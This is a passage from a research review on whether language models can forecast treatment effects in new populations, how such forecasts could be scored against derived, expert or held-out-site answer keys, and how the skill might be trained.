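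The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, which is about a third of the benefit that Kraft and colleagues found for the largest tutoring programmes. Its average error was 0.098. Predicting the average effect from the other papers each time would have given a median error of 0.082 and an average error of 0.122. Vivalt's main measure squares the errors, so that large misses count for more:

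| Forecast for the 21 papers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero effect every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | 0.023–0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

The forecasts also exaggerated effects much less than those in the *Nature* study. When Astra's forecast for one effect was 0.10 standard deviations higher than for another, the result was about 0.086 higher on average. If Astra had forecast every effect at twice its actual size, that difference would have been 0.05. The improvement could be due to newer models, asking for the effect directly, or the kind of trial. The uncertainty ranges were also realistic. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 75 to 83 percent.

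This is the strongest evidence so far that models can predict average effects. Every trial was new to the models, so in one sense every forecast was for a new setting, but the papers differ in treatment and outcome as well as in place. A model's whole advantage could come from the general pattern that cash usually does more than a text message, even if the model can't predict how the effect of either differs between Kenya and India.

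Vivalt's two simple forecasts are zero and the average of the other papers, and neither assumes that an earlier result for the same treatment will hold. Vivalt tried something close to that assumption on older data. For 47 combinations of a programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, Vivalt left out one paper at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, well above Astra's 0.053, but the two sets of papers are different and Vivalt warns that the figures are not directly comparable. Astra might have beaten this kind of forecast on the same trials, but nobody has shown that it would.

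Some of the questions are about effects in subgroups and could have tested the third ability, but Vivalt's main results combine them with all the others. Forecasts were somewhat more accurate when the registered plan was longer. This could mean that the models use details about the setting, but it could equally mean that economists write longer plans for studies whose results are easier to guess.

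### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, object to a common way of deciding whether to trust a simulation. A new setting usually has no trial to check the simulation against, so researchers check for what Li and Ji call statistical realism, which means that the simulated answers resemble those of real people, for example in their averages and in how much they vary. A treatment effect, however, is a difference between two sets of answers.

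Suppose people in a survey score 50 without a message and 54 with it. One model predicts 70 and 74, which is 20 points too high in both groups but gives the correct 4-point effect. Another predicts 52 and 52, which is within 2 points of people's answers in both groups but shows no effect.

Li and Ji tested language models' predictions against an experiment on 11 ways of communicating about climate change, covering 59,508 people in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each received a participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a tedious task that pays for tree planting. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, almost the same as two regressions based on human data (23 to 24 points). Their predictions of the treatment effects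 were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions.

Choosing the most realistic simulation made predictions of treatment effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models how similar people had answered, individual predictions improved, but errors in the treatment effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions about the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. A prompt built on a theory of environmental behaviour reduced the errors in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher selecting for realism would have rejected it.

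The models also seem to have predicted people's actions from their beliefs. In the human data, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with effort on the tree-planting task. The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. This is a serious weakness because policies usually aim to change what people do.

Li and Ji break the errors down by country, which few other studies do. The models did not reliably predict effects more accurately in countries where their answers were more realistic (the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10). This result is weaker than it looks, because with 62 countries and 12 conditions, there were only about 80 people per condition in each country. If their scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would typically move a country's measured effect by about 4 points, which would weaken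 any correlation. Chance affects the regressions' errors too, so it does not explain why the models' errors were twice as large. But the regressions had learned from human answers, and a board asking about an untested city would have none. Comparing the models with the regressions also does not show whether the models could beat a forecast that each message works equally well everywhere.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares simulated answers with a European survey in 30 countries. The average of neighbouring countries predicted a country's attitudes better than two open-weight language models did. Changing the answer format could even reverse a model's ranking of the countries. These results concern attitudes, not treatment effects, but a model that cannot accurately predict how two populations differ today is a doubtful guide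 to how differently they will respond to a treatment.

Li and Ji's objection does not undermine the encouraging results, because those results do not rely on realism. Ashokkumar and colleagues and Vivalt both compared predicted effects with measured ones, and Vivalt's models never played a participant. Li and Ji also used small, older models and a single topic, so their error rates are weak evidence about Astra.

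The objection applies instead to the next step, using a model where no trial exists. Hullman and colleagues point out that checking a model on experiments with known results cannot rule out systematic errors on a new one. Whether the model's accuracy will carry over is itself a question of external validity. They prefer to combine the model's simulated answers with answers from real participants and correct for the difference, which gives unbiased estimates if certain assumptions hold. A board would need some trial results of its own to do this, and city B has none.

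### Predicting who responds more

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the third ability. It used three foreign policy experiments in which people decided alone, discussed the question as equals, or advised a leader who then decided. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice mentions lives lost instead of lives saved. The second tested whether a deadlier incident looks more deliberate, and the third whether people think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. The human data cover 760 individuals and 771 groups. GPT-4o played each participant, usually with a profile drawn from the survey.

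For individuals, GPT-4o correctly predicted all three average effects, two of them positive and one too small to detect. For groups, it predicted the right direction in five of six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. The results also fit Li and Ji's argument. In two of the experiments, adding profiles brought the spread of GPT-4o's answers closer to that of human answers, but it had already predicted the effect correctly without them. In the third, adding profiles hardly changed the spread, yet it stopped GPT-4o from wrongly predicting an effect.

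Zhu and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o could predict which people respond more strongly to a treatment. GPT-4o matched the human results in 91 of 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic, all of them cases where neither showed a detectable difference. The people showed six differences that GPT-4o did not, and GPT-4o showed eleven that the people did not. Predicting no difference every time would have been right in 102 cases. But about five of 108 comparisons would look significant by chance alone, so there may have been almost no real differences to find, which means this is not a fair test of GPT-4o's skill.

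Zhu and colleagues also ran a test that resembles transport more closely. If a trial has recruited too many older people, for example, a researcher can use a model to predict the effect in the sample and in the full population, then add the difference to the trial's result. They tried this 120,000 times with deliberately skewed samples of the original participants. GPT-4o's adjustment pointed in the right direction in 54 percent of cases and brought the estimate closer to the full result in only 41 percent. On average, the unadjusted estimate, which assumes the effect doesn't change, was more accurate for every experiment and every sample size.

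### Vaccination in Sweden and Ghana

Predicting real behaviour in two very different countries is a more demanding test. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used two randomized trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against Covid-19. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, and four other treatments had little effect. In rural Ghana, the smaller of two cash payments raised it by 13.3 points and the larger by 11.2, while a health message may have had no effect.

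Batistoni and colleagues simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four open-weight models, two from the OLMo 2 family and two from Qwen3. They also fine-tuned the open-weight models in three ways: on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial itself, or on both. They then compared the predicted effects with those among participants whom the models had not seen. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

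| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| The pilot's own results, unchanged | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Five models as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| Four models fine-tuned on related studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Four models fine-tuned on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Four models fine-tuned on both | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |

Without the pilot, the four models predicted very different effects for the Swedish payment after fine-tuning on related studies: 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Part of the reason was that the training material contained only two cash incentives with a recorded effect on behaviour. One had raised vaccination by 1 point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it by 14.

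The released models also predicted the difference between the countries badly. GPT-4o and two of the others predicted that cash would increase vaccination in Sweden and reduce it in Ghana. In the trials, cash increased vaccination in both countries, apparently by more in Ghana, though the Ghanaian estimates are imprecise. The very small errors in the Ghana column are from the larger Qwen3 model, whose training data may have included the published results. Its errors in Sweden were 17.6 points or more.

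Fine-tuning on the pilot made the simulated participants much more realistic, and in most groups their vaccination rates were within sampling error of the real ones. The predicted effects also improved, but mostly because the models repeated the pilot's effects or predicted very little effect, and neither forecast requires a model. Even the best results in the last row don't prove skill, because the trials were too small to distinguish a good forecast from a forecast of no effect. Chance variation in the trials could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana.

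The models predicted poorly in Ghana because they mostly learned which of the pilot's villages had high vaccination rates, and this did not help them predict results in other villages. The prompts named each participant's village, and chance differences between villages dominated the pilot. The pilot put the effect of the smaller payment at 22.4 points and suggested that the larger one reduced vaccination. For villages the models had not seen, their predicted effect for the smaller payment fell to between 2 and 7 points, when the true effect was about 13.

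GPT-4o and these open-weight models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and Vivalt's results suggest that newer models are much better at predicting what treatments usually achieve. No one has tested whether they can also predict where a treatment will achieve more. Vivalt's subgroup questions could provide a first answer. For example, where a paper reports results for both men and women, one could subtract the forecast for men from the forecast for women and compare the result with the difference observed in the trial.

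## Where a reliable answer key could come from

A tester who checks a forecast against a trial uses the trial's result as the answer key. That result depends partly on chance, so a good forecast can look wrong. The tester could instead calculate the right answer from a causal diagram or ask experts for it. Calculating gives an exact answer but leaves out the hardest judgment, and experts often disagree about whether evidence applies to a population.

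### Deriving the answer from a diagram

A program can write as many transport questions as a tester wants. It would work roughly like this:

1. Draw a small causal graph with a treatment, an outcome and a few other variables, and add selection nodes at random.
2. Run the sID algorithm, which returns either a transport formula or the verdict that none exists.
3. Invent equations that fit the diagram. Use them to calculate the tables that the model will see and the true effect in the target population.
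4. Put the diagram into words, with a sentence for each arrow and for each mechanism that is the same in both places.

The equations give the true effect, so the tester can check the formula before using the question. The program can also draw diagrams that cover more than two places. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) uses a single diagram to mark how several source environments differ from a target. The tester could use a diagram like that to ask which cities' trials the board needs.

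A model can easily guess "cannot tell", so it should have to prove that answer. One task in Batzoglou's benchmark, ReplaySCM, gives a model a set of rules and asks for a different set that fits the same data, plus an intervention for which the two sets predict different results. A transport question could likewise ask for two versions of city B that match all the data but in which tutoring has different effects, and a computer could check them.

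Two other features of ReplaySCM are worth copying. It scores a model's rules by what they do, not how they are written, which would suit transport formulas because two correct formulas can look different. Its generator also screens out problems that simple shortcuts would solve. In transport questions, an obvious shortcut is to reweight whenever the question gives percentages for both cities.

The answer is exact for the diagram, but the story's wording may be ambiguous, as it was in some CLadder questions. Careful checking can fix that. A deeper problem is that the answer follows only if the story states which mechanisms are the same in both places, such as "pupils of the same age gain equally in both cities". The model then no longer has to work out whether they do, which is what the school board most needs to know.

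A tester could leave such sentences out and describe two real places instead, but then somebody has to decide which diagram is right.

### Asking experts

Reviewers who use GRADE make this kind of decision whenever they rate indirectness. In *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) collected 13,440 GRADE ratings from 2,252 Cochrane reviews. Their software searched the footnotes for the reviewers' reasons for lowering a rating, and dropped cases where the reasons didn't add up to the final grade. Programs trained on the results were poor at detecting indirectness, scoring between 0.3 and 0.4 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Šuster and colleagues attribute this mostly to the small number of examples.

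Footnotes also make an incomplete answer key. If none of them mentions indirectness, the reviewers may have compared the patients and found no problem, or they may not have compared them at all.

Trained raters agree fairly well about the overall certainty of evidence. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, had 15 members of the GRADE working group and 10 students rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was about 0.3 when they went by general impression and about 0.7 when they followed GRADE. But raters can agree that evidence is weak without agreeing that it comes from the wrong patients.

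Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, looked at the separate judgments. Two reviewers independently answered the same questions about each of 29 meta-analyses. On indirectness, they agreed as follows:

| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Do the studies' populations apply to the target population? | Below chance |
| Do the studies' interventions apply to the target intervention? | Below chance |
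| Was the follow-up long enough? | 0.47 |
| Did the studies avoid surrogate outcomes? | 1 |
| Did the studies compare the treatments directly? | 1 |

The reviewers agreed perfectly on questions they could answer by reading the studies, but no more than chance would predict on whether the populations matched. This weakens the case for using expert judgments as an answer key for external validity, though the study probably understates how well experts can agree. Six of the seven reviewers had no formal training in GRADE. Meader and colleagues also suspect that the target population was sometimes unclear, and the reviewers could not discuss it.

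Kappa can be misleading here too. Suppose each reviewer judged the population applicable in 27 of the 29 cases, but they picked different exceptions. They would agree on 25 cases, or 86 percent, yet kappa would be slightly below zero, because two people who nearly always say yes will agree about that often by chance. The key would still be useless for identifying mismatched populations, since the reviewers would not agree on any.

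An overall score for indirectness can hide disagreement about its components. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, fed answers to the same checklist into a program that rated indirectness as a whole. Two people using it agreed on the overall rating with a kappa of 0.69, despite very low agreement about populations and interventions, because the program gave surrogate outcomes the most weight.

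Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, left applicability out of their ratings because official guidance conflicted on whether it belonged there, and asked only about surrogate outcomes and direct comparisons. Their raters agreed every time in two reviews but only 41 percent of the time in a third, where one rater called everything direct. Hartling and colleagues also found that the same outcome could be direct in one review and not in another. Pain relief was a goal in itself for patients with a broken hip, but in a review of shoulder injuries it mattered as a step towards better function.

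An expert answer key needs a precise question. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists what a person still has to specify when software rates the certainty of the evidence, including the exact clinical question, the source of the baseline risk and the smallest effect that would matter to patients. Raters who fill in these details differently will disagree even if they read the evidence the same way.

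Using more raters also improves reliability. In Mustafa and colleagues' study, it rose to about 0.8 with four raters, but having pairs agree on a joint rating didn't improve it. Some disagreement will remain because, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently. I would record that disagreement in the answer key. If six out of ten experts expect age to matter, a model shouldn't lose marks for giving the same answer as the other four.

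Expert answer keys take a long time to produce. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis* (Arienti, 2025), thirteen assessors took a median of 160 to 481 minutes to rate each network meta-analysis (a review that compares several treatments at once) with GRADE. Their reliability still ranged only from 0.49 to 0.70.

Software may make the ratings more consistent. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that the GRADE working group is developing, with decision rules for every part of a rating. But a rule about when to lower a rating doesn't show whether older patients respond differently to a drug. Experts who agree can also all be wrong, as doctors may have been about heart rhythm and the safety of warfarin.

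### Models as graders

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies in which models graded the output of other systems. In studies that compared the models with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely by task. Very few of the 134 studies involved summarizing research evidence. Model graders may prefer the first of two answers, the longer one, fluent but weak reasoning, or the work of a related model. To reduce these biases, testers can shuffle the answers, hide who wrote them and control their length.

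Results conflict even for risk of bias, which has more explicit rules than indirectness. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, GPT-5 came close to human ratings. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, four other models, including o3 and DeepSeek v3, reached kappas of only 0.06 to 0.13 with the same rating tool.

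The choice of human raters may explain part of the conflict. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared o3 with two groups of people. The median kappa was 0.33 between o3 and the first group, 0.14 between o3 and the second, and only 0.28 between the two groups. o3 was therefore as good as a person if the first group's ratings served as the key, but clearly worse if the second group's did.

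Narrower questions seem to help. In a test on 38 studies of post-traumatic stress, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, found that language models and people often disagreed over vague or compound items. One item asked whether a paper reported group sizes for every statistical model it tried, and the language models tended to answer yes after finding them for one. After the researchers rewrote the checklist, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73. They also deleted several troublesome items, which may explain part of the gain.

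For external validity, I would use a model to check whether an answer includes the claim that larger tutoring groups would reduce the gain, but not to decide whether the claim is true.

### Hiding one site

Real results can settle questions that experts disagree on. The tester takes a trial that ran at many sites, shows the model the results from all but one, describes the remaining site, and asks the model to predict the effect there. Nobody needs to know the right diagram, because the withheld result reflects everything that differed between the sites.

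It also reflects chance. Suppose tutoring raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations in one city and 0.04 in another, each with a standard error of 0.05. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Getting it down to 0.05 takes a trial of about 1,600 pupils.) The difference between the cities is 0.06, and its standard error is:

`√(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07`

The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.20. If one model predicted no difference and another predicted a difference of 0.12, we couldn't tell from these two cities which was closer to the truth. To reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.02, each city would need about 20,000 pupils.

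Pooling many pairs is more practical. For each pair, the model picks the city where it expects the larger effect, and the tester subtracts the other city's measured effect from the chosen city's. A model that guesses will average about zero. Suppose the true gap is 0.06 in every pair. A model that always picks correctly will average 0.06, and with 25 pairs the standard error of that average is only 0.014. A model that picks correctly 60 percent of the time will average 0.6 × 0.06 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.012, and the tester would need about 400 pairs to distinguish that from guessing.

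Those pairs have to be independent. The seven microcredit experiments that Meager combined make 21 pairs, but each experiment is in six of them, so one unlucky result would distort all six. A test that could detect modest skill therefore needs hundreds of sites from many trials. The effects also have to vary between sites. In most of the experiments in *Many Labs 2*, they varied so little that there was almost nothing to predict.

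The no-change baseline should use every result that the model sees. Suppose the true effect is identical in ten cities. A forecast that carries over one city's result will have a mean squared error of 0.0050, half from chance in that city and half from chance in the hidden one. Carrying over the average of the other nine cities reduces the error to 0.0028. A model could easily beat the first forecast just by averaging, without using any information about how the cities differ.

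Testers can learn more by asking for probabilities. In the pairs with a true gap of 0.06, chance will reverse the measured order about one time in five. Even a model that always knew the better city should therefore give it only an 80 percent chance of coming out ahead. The Brier score rewards this. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

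| Forecast for each pair | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No change, so 50 percent for either city | 0.25 |
| 100 percent for the truly better city | 0.20 |
| 80 percent for the truly better city | 0.16 |

Hidden sites can't test everything, because the sites of one trial usually share a protocol and an outcome measure, so they differ more in their people and surroundings than in the treatment. Places that agree to host a trial may also be unusual. But some trials vary more than the place. In the Kenyan trial of contract teachers, a tester could show a model the results where the charity did the hiring and hide those where the government did.

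### Safeguards against shortcuts

A model can do well on any of these keys for the wrong reasons, but paired questions make that harder. For the patient considering carotid surgery, one version of the question can change only the surgeon's complication rate and another only the country. The change of country is meant to be irrelevant, so a model that lowers its estimate of the benefit both times is reacting to any difference at all. Nobody has run a trial on the altered patient, so the tester has to score these cases by calculation or expert judgment instead of by outcomes.

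The test also needs plenty of findings that do carry over, with separate scores for the two kinds of error. Suppose 80 findings out of 100 carry over. A model that predicts every finding will carry over is right 80 percent of the time but misses all 20 failures. Another model correctly identifies 15 of the failures but wrongly rejects 15 of the sound findings, so it is also right 80 percent of the time. Separate scores would show this difference, which would matter to a school board using either model.

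A tester can't use noisy results to label a single site a success or a failure. But the tester can compare the average gap a model predicts across many pairs of sites with the average measured gap. If the model predicts an average gap of 0.10 and the measured average is 0.05, the model is overestimating how much sites differ.

Testers should choose their sites before they see the results. Even if an effect were the same everywhere, about one pair of sites in 20 would have estimates more than 0.14 apart by chance when each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Someone who searched the results for striking cases where a finding didn't carry over would collect many of these flukes.

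The hidden results should be newer than the model's training data. Removing names from older results is not enough, since Fezzi's models recognised many trials from their design alone. It is safest to record the forecasts before anyone publishes the results. The key is no longer reliable for newer models that have trained on those results, so testers need a steady supply of new trials. Derived questions are easier to replace, but a model trained on questions from the same generator may have learned its patterns. This is a bigger problem if developers use the key as a reward in training.

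### A proposed test item

The following item is a proposal, with invented numbers. Twelve cities have each run a trial of the same tutoring programme, and the twelfth has not yet published its result. In the other eleven, younger pupils gained 2 points and older pupils 10. Seventy percent of the pupils were younger, so the average gain was 4.4. The model receives these results and a description of the twelfth city:

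> Sixty percent of the pupils are older. Each tutor takes four pupils at a time instead of one. Pupils outside the programme already have daily reading practice in small groups. All pupils wear uniforms. The test is the same as in the other cities.

The model then answers three questions, each with its own key:

1. **Derived:** If age were the only difference that mattered, what would the average gain be? The transport formula gives 6.8 points.
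2. **Expert:** Which of the other differences would change the gain, and in which direction? Five trained raters have answered separately, without seeing the result. A difference counts towards the score only if at least four of them agree on it.
3. **Outcome:** How likely is it that the measured gain will be above 4.4 points? Once the city publishes its result, the tester calculates the Brier score and compares it with the 0.25 that a no-change forecast of 50 percent would get. This score means little until the tester has averaged it over hundreds of sites.

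In a second version of the item, each tutor takes one pupil at a time, as in the other cities. The first answer should still be 6.8, and the model should no longer list group size. The probability it gives should rise if the raters expected larger groups to reduce the gain. In a third version, the pupils don't wear uniforms, and none of the answers should change.

The tester should report the three scores separately. A model might calculate 6.8 correctly and then give the same probability regardless of group size. That model can use the formula but doesn't account for what the formula leaves out. Another might match the raters' judgments on every difference and still forecast no better than the baseline. If several models did that over hundreds of sites, I would start to doubt the raters' judgments.

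## How the skill could be trained

Developers can also train a model by rewarding it when its answers match an answer key. Nobody seems to have published work that does this for transport, the skill of judging whether a result carries over to a stated population. Researchers have trained models on related skills, mostly calculations on causal graphs, and their results give some idea of how far such gains extend beyond the training questions.

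### Rewarding checked answers

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a model attempts each question several times, a program compares the final answers with the key, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They used a program that drew random graphs of ten variables, generated a rule for each variable, and wrote questions that included the probabilities needed for an answer. The seven types of question included average effects, effects among the people who had the treatment, and effects that work through an intermediate variable.

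The model first imitated a small number of worked solutions. Chen and colleagues then compared several ways of continuing, and tested the results on a benchmark called CaLM:

| Training | Correct answers on CaLM |
|---|---|
| None | 27.2% |
| Imitating a few worked solutions | 51.0% |
| The same, then comparing good and bad solutions | 52.4% |
| The same, then imitating thousands more solutions | 70.2% |
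| The same, then reinforcement learning | 93.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, without this training | 55.4% |

The comparison with o3 favors the trained model, because Chen and colleagues generated its training questions with the same procedure that produced CaLM. The rise from 51.0 to 93.5 percent is a better measure of what reinforcement learning added. Much of that gain remained when the wording changed. When the questions no longer named the type of calculation, models trained with two versions of reinforcement learning still averaged about 90 percent, while the model trained only to imitate solutions fell to about 40. But every test used the same seven types of question, and none of them is about whether a finding carries over to other people or settings.

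Chen and colleagues tested a skill similar to recognizing that the data cannot settle an effect. They removed two necessary facts from each question and told the model to report when something was missing. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 51.9 to 86.5 percent, even though the training questions appear to have been complete. But a model that always reported missing facts would have scored 100 percent, so the test would need some complete questions, with the same instruction, to show whether the model had learned when to abstain.

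Reinforcement learning also depends on the model getting some answers right before training starts. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models of three sizes a full description of a causal graph, including every probability. The 3-billion-parameter models rarely succeeded when they reasoned step by step. After reinforcement learning, they often skipped the calculation and guessed.

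After training, models with 7 billion parameters or more made fewer errors such as treating an intervention as an observation, the mistake that favoured the wrong treatment in Park and Lee's clinic. They did better on questions about observing and intervening than models that had learned to state the answer directly. They also did better on types of question that were missing from their training, which is encouraging for transport because transport questions would be another new type.

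Counterfactual questions were an exception. When Lu and colleagues trained models on them, reinforcement learning did worse than direct answering at every model size, and hints about the right method barely helped. Chen and colleagues' model did well on counterfactuals, perhaps because it had started from worked solutions and its questions supplied the necessary probabilities. Starting with worked solutions would probably also help when training a model on transport.

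A model may give a correct answer with reasoning that is no use to a school board. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that cuts a model's written reasoning short at different points and checks whether its answer changes. The paper concludes that rewarding final answers does not ensure that the reasoning influences the answer or that a reader can verify the reasoning. A model could therefore learn to give the right verdict on city B with an explanation that had little to do with how it reached that verdict.

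### Teaching the rules of causal graphs

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained models on examples of causal rules. Each example contains a description of a small causal graph, a claim about it and a label showing whether the claim is correct. For instance, if A causes B and B causes C, the claim that A causes C is labelled correct.

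One of their rules, d-separation, determines whether holding some variables fixed blocks every path between two others. Deciding whether a set of variables is S-admissible requires the same kind of check, so this training comes close to teaching the transport rule. However, none of the examples compared two populations.

Vashishtha and colleagues trained a tiny model only on chains of three to six variables, with no other text, so it could not have learned the rules beforehand. It could then apply them to chains of up to 15 variables and to graphs with branches. For the rule about causes of causes, however, a model trained only on chains with every arrow pointing forward could handle longer chains but not branches. Adding chains with some of the arrows reversed enabled it to handle branches too.

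Fine-tuning an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on such examples raised its score on another team's multiple-choice questions about d-separation from 33 to 50 percent. The training can therefore improve performance on questions written by other people, but the model still got half of them wrong.

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* is less encouraging. Its fine-tuned models had trouble with new causal chains, new kinds of scenario and related tasks. They had learned from observations of particular invented worlds, whereas Vashishtha and colleagues trained theirs on general rules. That may explain the different results, but the studies differ in many other ways.

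A developer could train a model in the same way on transport questions, with verdicts from the sID algorithm, but nobody seems to have tried this. The examples would need to include a mix of cases like age, swimming certificates and home reading. Otherwise the model could learn to reweight every time.

### Learning from past experiments

Graph exercises can't teach a model how tutors or vaccination payments work in practice, but results from real experiments might. So far, fine-tuning on such results has had mixed success. For vaccination, Batistoni and colleagues fine-tuned models on related studies, but the models gave very different answers about Sweden.

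Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, left the model unchanged and used human data to choose its prompts. They began with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Among 108 students, the most common requests were 17 and 18. GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of attempts, and models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on this game also mostly chose 19.

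Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which described a player who thinks a certain number of steps ahead. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Find the mixture of prompts whose answers best match the students' choices in the original game.
2. Check that mixture on two variants of the game, for which they also had human results.
3. Use it unchanged to predict new games before anyone has played them.

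In four new games with 955 online participants, the mixture reduced prediction error by 53 to 73 percent compared with GPT-4o alone. In some of these games, it also predicted the new participants' choices better than the students' original choices did. This is close to beating a no-change baseline, which few of the forecasting studies have tried to do.

Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 games, drew 1,500 of them at random and recruited 4,500 people to play. On average, the mixture assigned people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o alone did, and 1.48 times as much as an established model of strategic thinking. Because the games were drawn at random, these averages should hold for the whole collection. They are weak evidence about anything outside it, such as a tutoring programme, because all the games are variants of one original and the mixture forecast people's choices,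 not a treatment's effect.

Prompts that told GPT-4o to always pick a particular number could match the students perfectly in the original game, but they did worse than GPT-4o alone on both variants. A close fit in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will work in another, and testing on the variants revealed this problem before the new games did. With prompts based on historical figures, the procedure gave Julius Caesar 89 percent of the weight and still fitted the original game badly.

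This also helps explain why Li and Ji found that choosing prompts for realism could make predicted effects less accurate. They chose prompts using people who had not received any treatment, so the choice could not take treatment effects into account. For tutoring, it would make more sense to choose prompts by how well they predict the gains in several cities, then test them in other cities.

A developer could fine-tune a model on the same data, but there may not be enough of it. Lu and colleagues used 8,000 training examples for each type of question, and just testing for a modest skill at comparing sites takes hundreds of independent pairs. For now, it seems better to train on generated questions and keep most of the real results for testing.

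### Dividing the work

A model may not need to learn the whole skill. It could list plausible effect modifiers and draft a selection diagram, and a program could then run the sID algorithm and calculate the effect. Someone who knows both the study setting and the new one would check the assumptions, especially the claims that a mechanism is the same in both.

Models draw familiar diagrams much better than new ones. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested a method based on a language model on a textbook diagram called Asia and a recent diagram of Alzheimer's disease. The method scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's diagram, on a scale where 1 means drawing every correct arrow and no others. Combining the model's draft with a statistical algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

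The Asia network is probably in the models' training data. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), GPT-5 nano reproduced it almost perfectly from its name alone. For another network with 15 arrows, the same model listed 15 arrows, of which two were correct.

The 0.54 may understate the draft's quality. Five specialists had drawn the Alzheimer's graph, and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported. They disagreed substantially, so a single specialist's draft would not have scored 1 either. Srivastava and colleagues also chose older models because they could not have seen the graph, and newer ones may do better.

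None of these studies tested whether a model could identify where two populations differ, which is what selection nodes record. In *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, researchers had GPT-4 draft causal links from variable names and combined them with clinical expertise and published research. A model might infer from variable names that age affects reading scores, but not whether pupils in city B are older.

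Models seem to find many of the effect modifiers that specialists would list, though published accuracy figures are scarce. In *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis*, Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk checked models' lists of confounders against assessments by a German health agency. A confounder influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare, but it doesn't necessarily change the treatment's effect, as an effect modifier does. The same design would work for effect modifiers.

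Some companies already divide the work in roughly this way when they compare drugs that no trial has tested against each other. In *From Feasibility to Findings*, Singh, Sharma and Kaur had a model judge whether 12 liver cancer trials were similar enough to combine, then recommend a method. A statistics program ran the analysis, and experts rated the model's reports 80 to 90 percent usable. In Sharma, Singh and colleagues' *A Generative AI-Driven Framework for Feasibility Assessment of Indirect Treatment Comparisons*, an expert rated a similar report 85 percent ready. Both evaluations come from the company that built the systems, and neither gives the number of important differences the model missed, so a report rated 90 percent usable could still omit a difference that changes the answer.

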